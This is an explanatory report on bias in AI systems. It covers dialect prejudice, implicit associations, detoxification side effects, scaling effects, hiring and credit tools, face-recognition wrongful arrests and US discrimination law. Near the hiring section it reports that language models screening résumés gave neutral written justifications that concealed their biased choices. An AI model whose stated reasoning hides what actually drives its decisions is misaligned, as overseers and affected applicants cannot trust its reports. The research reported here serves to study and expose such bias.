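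HELM's results show a different problem with low bias scores, which many models probably got because they couldn't follow the passage well enough to apply a stereotype. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 89.5% of BBQ questions correctly, the next two models got 48.4% and 44.9%, and no other model got more than 40%. Choosing at random among the three options would get 33%. The three most accurate models also showed the strongest bias on questions without enough information.

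Tuning can also teach a model not to guess. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of such questions. It got only 2% wrong, so its bias score could not exceed 2.

### The cost of removing toxic text

Developers can also steer a finished model away from abusive text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2. One trains the model further on harmless comments to weaken what it learned from abusive ones. Another, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers as it generates text. A third, GeDi, combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model. The fourth generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

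The researchers measured the side effects with perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. On harmless tweets, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the ratio rose steadily as the researchers increased GeDi's strength.

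They also asked online workers to compare the treated models' continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect, with the untreated model's. The treated models' text was less toxic but usually less fluent. All the treated models tended to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods learned from. As described earlier, annotators tend to mislabel African American English as toxic, and the abusive comments in such data mention minorities unusually often.

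Some of the damage may simply come from a mismatch in sources. The detoxifying data came from comment sections and the test data from Twitter, which would hurt performance more on any dialect that is rare in comment sections. The experiment also used only one small model, from 2019. Still, reward models can repeat the problem in newer systems. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against African American English in reward models.

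### Prejudice about dialect

Filtering and tuning mostly target openly offensive statements. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice that appears when nobody mentions race. They showed 12 models tweets in African American English or standard American English, followed each with a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to different adjectives. In one version, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

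When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives it most strongly linked with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The adjectives it most strongly linked with writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models' hidden associations most closely resembled the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study.

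The prejudice also affected simulated decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were described as murderers, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of standard English users. No court would try someone this way, so the figures indicate the direction of the bias but not its likely size in practice.

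Larger models expressed less prejudice when asked about African Americans directly, but showed more prejudice about African American English, even though they had lower perplexity on it. A model can therefore become better at understanding a group's language while its associations with that group become more negative.

The evidence on size is fairly good because the researchers tested several sizes of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and the versions within each family shared a design and training data. Comparisons across families are less clear because the only models tuned with human feedback, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also much larger than the rest.

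Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of tuning by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They scored each model's adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for direct questions but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for dialect, a difference that chance could explain. Other changes between the two models could have contributed to the rise for direct questions.

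Collecting more text in African American English would not necessarily help. The web contains parodies of the dialect as well as genuine examples, and a model trained on both may predict the dialect better while also learning the mockery. Developers would need to know who wrote the text and in what context.

### Word associations and decisions

Bai and colleagues tested for implicit association bias, meaning stereotypes that appear in indirect tests of a model that rejects them when asked directly. They gave models two names or groups and a list of words, and asked which of the two went with each word. If the groups are a and b, the score is

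share of a's words that fit the stereotype of a + share of b's words that fit the stereotype of b − 1

In one test, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences or mathematics, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another test, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

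In a second test, a model wrote profiles of two people and then decided which of them should do what. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time.

The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19 of the stereotypes in each test. Larger models generally had stronger word associations, but neither bias in decisions nor the rate at which models refused to answer showed a relationship with size.

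The comparison covered only eight models from different developers, and its ranking by size was approximate because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the sizes of theirs. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same split with larger models. At 405 billion parameters, the score for open stereotyping had fallen to 0.03, while the score for implicit stereotyping had risen to about 0.72. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found implicit biases across more than 50 models.

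Part of the increase may reflect skill, since a prompt that lists two groups and a set of stereotyped words resembles a puzzle, and a stronger model may be better at spotting the expected solution. Bai and colleagues don't think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, because it could mean that a model can't recognise stereotypes. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed one of these word lists in a stereotyped way, then pointed out the bias when the researcher asked whether it could be wrong. But that is only one example, and GPT-4 largely failed to detect bias in its own answers when Bai and colleagues asked it to check them.

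Whether word associations cause harm depends on their link with decisions. When GPT-4 did a word-association task and a decision task in the same prompt, moving from no association bias to the maximum multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But the model's first answer could have influenced its second. The link was also found within one model, so it doesn't imply that models with stronger associations make worse decisions than other models.

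### Larger image datasets

Developers usually enlarge the training data along with the model. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the two by testing 14 image models of two general sizes, each trained on either 400 million or 2 billion captioned pictures. Each model chose labels for portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset.

With more data, the models were less likely to label people as apes but more likely to label them as criminals. The increase in criminal labels depended on the size of the model.

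| Change in probability of "criminal" with more data | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | −20% | +65% |
| Latino men | −47% | +69% |

These are relative changes, so a 65% increase would raise a probability of 20% to 33%. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more of the associations in their captions, including the hostile ones. The study doesn't test this directly.

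The larger dataset also differed in content. Girrbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that hateful material was more common in it, and a study in which moving to it doubled the gender skew of the resulting models. The change in "criminal" labels may therefore come from a worse mix of captions as well as a larger number of them.

The set of labels the models could choose from makes this look more common than it would be in use. An earlier study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), found that one model trained on the smaller dataset chose "human being" for only 18.6% of the faces, and a model trained on the larger one chose it for 9.4%. People rarely caption a portrait "human being", so the models were more likely to choose the other labels. But that was true for every group, so it can't explain why the results differed by race.

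More data from another source had the opposite effect. Ngo reports that a model Meta trained on randomly chosen Instagram pictures was less likely than models trained on ImageNet to associate people with crime or non-human labels. Instagram has far more pictures of people, with slightly more women than men, whereas men aged 15 to 29 were the largest group in ImageNet.

### How newer models score

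HELM Safety, the most recent broad comparison in the 2026 AI Index, averages five tests. One is BBQ, and the others mostly cover dangerous requests, abusive conversations and needless refusals. The highest possible score is 1.

| Model | HELM Safety average |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 0.89 |
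| Grok 4 | 0.84 |

A model that averages 0.98 across the five tests must have scored at least about 0.9 on BBQ, even if it got perfect scores on the other four. Grok 4's lower average is a much less precise guide to its BBQ score, because the model could have lost points on any of the five. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score, since o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 are all reasoning models.

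A high score also doesn't rule out the indirect biases described above. In the hiring game with invented groups, o3 separated the groups more than any other model tested. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) warns that passing a few benchmarks doesn't show that a model treats people fairly. The HELM comparison includes no models released after November 2025.

Developers could fill the gap in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but few report comparable results. Stanford HAI looked for seven leading models' results on nine tests of safety and responsible AI, including BBQ, and found that most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the tests. Nearly all the developers reported results on standard tests of ability. They also run internal safety evaluations, but rarely publish them in a form that outsiders can compare.

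Information about training data is even scarcer. In a comparison of 14 models' openness, only two earned any points for disclosing their main training data. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a new model is less biased because of its size, its data or its tuning.

### Which biases change with size

The answer depends on the kind of bias and on what else changes along with size.

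| Kind of bias | As models grow | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open stereotypes in direct answers | Falls | Fairly strong, though the largest models often have more tuning |
| Translation gap between "he" and "she" | Falls | Moderate: one family, three sizes |
| Relative gap in predicting two American dialects | Stays level | Moderate: the Gopher family |
| Prejudice triggered by dialect | Rises | Fairly strong: several sizes in each of three families |
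| Implicit word associations | Rises | Moderate: few controlled comparisons, and skill may contribute |
| Biased choices between two people | No clear pattern | Weak: eight models from different developers |
| Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Rises in small untuned models, then levels off; no clear pattern across companies | Moderate: depends heavily on data and tuning |
| "Criminal" labels for Black and Latino men | Rises in larger image models when the dataset also grows | Moderate: 14 models, but the datasets differ in content |

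Filters, raters and standard tests check for open stereotyping, which may explain why it has fallen while indirect forms have not. Model size still has an effect, but to measure it, a developer would have to hold the data and tuning fixed and test for both open and indirect bias.

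## How biased outputs disadvantage people in hiring, policing, care and credit

Benchmarks measure a system's output, but how an organisation uses that output determines whether anyone loses a job, a loan or a place in a treatment programme. Many organisations compare a score with a cut-off.

### From a score to a decision

A cut-off turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in treatment. If a bank lends to everyone above 60, applicants who score 59 and 61 get opposite answers, even if the score isn't accurate enough to tell them apart.

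Cut-offs can also lead to different outcomes for groups that are equally qualified. Suppose a lender wants to know how reliably people repay debts. In both group A and group B, true reliability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of each group falls between 40 and 60. The lender can't observe reliability directly, so it uses a test result that equals true reliability plus a random error. The error averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 5 in group A and 10 in group B, perhaps because the lender has fewer records about people in group B.

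Because the results contain errors, the best estimate of an applicant's reliability lies somewhere between the test result and the average:

estimate = w × result + (1 − w) × 50

w = 10² / (10² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the error. The weight w is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so estimates for group B stay closer to 50. A test result of 65 gives an estimate of 62 in group A but 57.5 in group B. With a cut-off of 60, the lender approves the applicant from group A and rejects the one from group B.

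| Cut-off | Truly above it, in each group | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 84% | 87% | 92% |

At the highest cut-off, an applicant whose true reliability is 65 has a 69% chance of approval in group A and a 31% chance in group B. At the lowest cut-off, group B's less accurate test helps the group, because few estimates fall far below the average. Noisy scores therefore hurt a group most when only a minority of applicants can pass.

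This result depends on the pull towards the average. If the lender compared raw test results with 60, it would approve 24% of group B and 19% of group A, because test errors would lift more people in group B above 60. But a model trained to keep its errors small produces the pull automatically, because when the details about a person are uninformative, a prediction near the average has the lowest expected error.

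### Thin credit files

Something similar happens in American mortgage lending. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) use a version of this formula to model a lender. They studied the credit records of 50 million people, inferring race and ethnicity from names and addresses.

Researchers tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Because lenders never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid a mortgage, the researchers checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards, within two years. They measured accuracy as the chance that the score ranks someone who kept up with payments above someone who defaulted. Accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

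A shortage of minority borrowers in the training data doesn't seem to explain why credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson built their own scoring models from the records of 364,979 applicants, including more than 80,000 from minorities, and found similar gaps in accuracy. The gap barely changed when they gave minority applicants more weight in training or trained a separate model for them.

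Some of the error came from having too little information about each person, which Chen and colleagues call noise. On the same measure, where guessing scores 0.5, VantageScore's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on record, and the score predicted less well for people who did. Such differences in credit files accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps.

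The rest of the gap is harder to explain and was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, did not narrow it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

Historical inequality helps explain why some people have little information in their credit files. A person who can't get a loan doesn't build a record of repaying one, so the next lender sees little information too.

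Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally accurate across groups would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people lenders now reject even though lending to them would make economic sense. These are projections from an economic model, and nobody has tested them in a real market. If they are roughly right, sparse data causes a large part of the disadvantage, and other differences between applicants, including real differences in default risk, cause the rest.

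### Medical costs as a stand-in for need

In the best-known case from health care, the developers had plenty of patient data but chose the wrong label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that picks patients with complex illnesses for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, American organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

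The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The software automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. It also referred everyone above the 55th percentile to a doctor, who could consider enrolling them.

The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the following year's care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same predicted costs. At the cut-off for automatic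 selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on patients' actual illnesses that no software would have in advance, so it is a better measure of the disparity than of what a new algorithm could achieve.

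In a second experiment, which gives a more realistic figure, the researchers trained new models on this hospital's patients and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients ranked highest when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up.

Both models learned from the same patients, so missing patients can't explain the difference between them. The harm came from the label, which historical inequality had made misleading. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination by doctors and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Leaving race out of the software's inputs did not prevent the problem.

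Doctors could have corrected some of the bias when they decided whom to enrol, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

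In hiring, the standard example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, drew on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations to detect some 50,000 terms in résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

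Amazon's hiring models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had found that the models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. The models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found, but the team could not be sure that the models would not use other proxies for gender.

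Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and some of its results looked almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

The shortage of women in the training data is only one possible explanation for the Amazon case, although people often cite the case as proof of what such a shortage does. The shortage could have lowered women's scores directly if the models gave higher scores to people who resembled past applicants. But if the models learned from which applicants Amazon had hired, they could have copied unfair decisions instead. Dastin doesn't report what the models treated as success, so his account doesn't show how much each factor contributed. It also gives no evidence that any particular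 woman was denied a job because of the tool.

### One screening company and 156 employers

Much better evidence comes from a tool that employers did use. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

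Pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in its database. The model scores every applicant from 0 to 1. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a score below it as "do not recommend". Each position receives about 2,400 applications on average, so an employer is unlikely to look at applicants who aren't recommended.

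Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. American regulators look for cases in which a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. No group's rate here was below four-fifths of the rate for White applicants.

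Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of Black and 50% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 50% of Black and 80% of White applicants for finance jobs. If each group's applicants split evenly between the two types of job, the pooled rate is 65% for both groups, even though the tool treats them very differently within each type.

Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found that 10.6% fell below the threshold for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions fell below the threshold, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed.

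Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, misstates one of these results. It gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions, but that is the share of applications, and the share of applicants was 31%. The summary also claims that the tools "increase racial bias", which the study can't show because it doesn't compare the same employers with and without the software.

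Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The figure was 4% for those who applied for ten. As a rough benchmark, if each decision were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people would be rejected all four times (0.418⁴) and about 1 in 6,000 all ten times. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and still found significantly more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

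One reason different employers' rejections may be linked is that pymetrics stores the results of an applicant's games for 330 days and reuses them when the person applies elsewhere. Some employers also shared the same model. By contrast, a reanalysis of an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms found that the rejections were consistent with independent decisions.

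Applying to more positions would reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere, but slowly. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, 52 models recommended even the least successful applicant. People would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The study doesn't establish why the racial gaps arose. If a company's 50 employees were mostly White or came from similar backgrounds, under-representation could have contributed. The employees might also reflect earlier discrimination, which would be historical bias. Being a current employee is also an imperfect label for being good at the job. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, although the company says it tries to remove bias from each one. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The study also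 has no measure of how good anyone would have been at the job, so some of the people whom every model rejected may have been poor candidates.

It is also unclear how managers used the recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm helped employers find better or less conventional candidates. They also cite research in which people who saw algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who did not.

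### Names on résumés

Employers can also use a language model to screen résumés. To test for discrimination, researchers give a model applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Some of the results are the opposite of what one would expect from past discrimination.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a telephone interview for 6,007 real job openings. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended inviting candidates with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and it favoured men by 1.9 points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of these newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant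 gap by race or gender.

The evidence for a difference between generations is limited because it includes only one older model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar preference for women in a Japanese setting, where four of five models gave significantly higher scores to candidates with female names.

Gaps between groups can grow when a hiring test becomes more realistic. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. When the researchers added details such as the company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names would not fully solve this, because some models treated graduates of historically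 Black colleges differently when membership of a college alumni group replaced the names. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal numbers. They calculated how a model's numbers differed, on average, between text about one group and text about the other. While the model read a résumé, they moved its numbers along that difference to the midpoint between the groups, so that candidates from both looked alike in that respect. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1.

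In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them than for men with identical résumés. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap, though a smaller one. They gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and each model read them both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher salary estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test where only names, titles and pronouns differed, men got higher estimates from three of four models acting as a recruiter,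 but from only one of four acting as an expert.

These experiments isolate the effect of a name well because nothing else changes. They provide much less evidence about what causes that effect. The older preference for White men could come from patterns in the training text. Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from later training to make models behave better. That would fit the gap between direct and indirect bias in the previous section, but they did not test this explanation. A preference for Black or female candidates is still unequal treatment. The experiments also do not show how many people have lost real jobs, since all the applicants were fictitious or anonymous and no employer acted on the answers.

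### Arrests after false face matches

Harm to individuals is much easier to document in policing. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom American police wrongfully arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Angela Lipps was looking after four young children in Tennessee when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

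A false match leads to jail only if an officer acts on it, and in many of these cases officers ignored obvious reasons for doubt. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

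Checks that seem independent can repeat face-recognition software's mistakes. The software searches a database for people who look like the suspect, so even a wrong match is likely to be a lookalike. If police put that person's photograph in a line-up with people who look less similar to the suspect, a witness will tend to choose the lookalike. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. In other cases, the only check was by an officer who compared the matched photograph with the suspect's picture and also thought they looked alike.

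Similarity scores can add false confidence if people read them as the probability that a match is correct. In Florida, software gave Robert Dillon's photograph a score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. If ten people in a database score at least 93%, at most one of them can be the suspect, so their average chance of being the suspect is at most 10%. The system used algorithms from Idemia, whose software made no false matches over a range of settings in the British laboratory test described earlier. The versions may differ, but good results on clear photographs evidently don't protect people from false matches in police work.

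Judges may not know that a warrant request relies on face recognition. When Louisiana officers sought warrants to arrest Randal Reid, their sworn statements cited "a credible source" and did not mention the technology, Biometric Update reports. The ACLU accuses the police in Dillon's case of hiding evidence that he could not have committed the crime (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026).

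Written rules have not always helped either. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, treats face matches only as leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and he accuses a detective of relying on the match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

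Unrepresentative training data can raise a group's rate of false matches, so it may have contributed to some of these arrests. Most of the people in the known American cases are Black, which fits that explanation. But the same pattern could also arise if police searched for Black suspects more often, or if their databases held a disproportionate number of Black people. Yu and Wessler do not trace any of the false matches to training data, and some of those arrested, including Kimberlee Williams, are White.

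In Britain, the solicitor Iain Gould argues that his client Alvi Choudhury's skin colour and age made a false match more likely (*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, 2026). The laboratory results for Asian men and for people in their twenties make a higher risk plausible for these groups in general, but they can't show what caused a particular match. Human error is better documented than faulty data in all these cases, and more careful police work would probably have prevented most of the arrests.

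### Stereotypes that reach readers

Outputs can also cause representational harm, even without a cut-off or decision. There is much less evidence on how stereotyped outputs affect readers than on how biased outputs affect loans or medical care.

Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate a salary and write a short recommendation for each résumé. The recommendations for women contained more adjectives about warmth and fewer about agency (qualities such as decisiveness). Most of the difference followed stereotyped wording that the researchers had put into the résumés, so the models were mainly passing on a stereotype from the application to the recommendation's reader. Names and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect.

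Stereotypes may change what readers believe. In the image-search experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, people's estimates of workers' ages varied with the gender of the person in the picture they chose. The wording of a recommendation could influence a manager in a similar way, and someone could lose a job or be paid less as a result. Keita and colleagues tested only models, so their results can't show whether this happens.

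## What discrimination law requires of training data

American discrimination law governs how employers, lenders and landlords treat people. It has no general rule about the data behind a decision, so people who think a system treated them unfairly have to challenge the result. The European Union's AI Act also regulates the data itself.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An employer commits disparate treatment by deliberately treating someone worse because of a protected trait, for example by refusing to interview women. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but harms one group more than others. Such a practice can be unlawful without proof of intent, according to the National Law Review.

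The Supreme Court accepted the idea of disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power had required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These rules kept out far more Black workers than White ones, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

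*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) outlines how a disparate impact case normally proceeds. The plaintiff has to show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose, which under Title VII means it is job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would discriminate less.

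Harm from unrepresentative data usually falls under disparate impact because nobody intended it. Suppose a company trains a résumé screener on 500 current employees, of whom 10 are Black, and the model then rejects Black applicants more often. Those applicants can challenge the disparity without proving whether it came from too few examples, wrong labels or historical bias. Knowing the cause would help them propose an alternative, such as retraining the model on better labels. If the developer had left Black employees out of the data to disadvantage Black applicants, that would be disparate treatment.

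### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies adopted a rough test for disparate impact in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose a screening tool passes 100 of 200 White applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants. The pass rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, so the tool fails the test, which requires at least 0.8. It would have had to pass at least 40 Black applicants to meet that threshold.

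The next table compares this example with three others.

| White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Ratio | Below 0.8? | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | Yes | Unlikely |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Yes | Easily |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | No | Almost certainly not |
| 950 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 | 0.89 | No | Almost certainly not |

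The second tool has the lowest ratio but provides the weakest evidence, because one more successful Black applicant would have raised its ratio to 0.8. The fourth tool passes the test even though it rejects 15% of Black applicants and only 5% of White ones. Under the guidelines, agencies can disregard a low ratio based on very few people, and they can treat a smaller gap as disparate impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

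A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer can still justify the practice. The ratio also doesn't show whether the training data was balanced, because a tool can pass or fail the test either way.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Workday sells recruiting software and says more than 11,500 organisations use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

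The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' current workforces, which could reproduce existing racial bias, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes this, and told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, a model can pick up proxies for these traits. Mobley's résumé, for instance, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college.

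Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the company could be liable as an agent of those customers. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Lin rejected his other argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found candidates for employers.

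Lin illustrated the point with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool would not know this, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor could be held liable as the employers' agent.

She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, she reasoned that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, made it plausible that the software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications. At this stage, judges assume that a plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the data was biased.

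Three more plaintiffs have since joined the case. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) and *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describe which claims survived a June 2026 ruling.

| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in 2024 |
| Disparate impact on Black applicants, women and people over 40 | Continuing |
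| Disparate impact on disabled applicants | Continuing, including a claim that the tools treat signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed because the plaintiffs added it without the court's permission |
| Claims under California law | Continuing, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from California |

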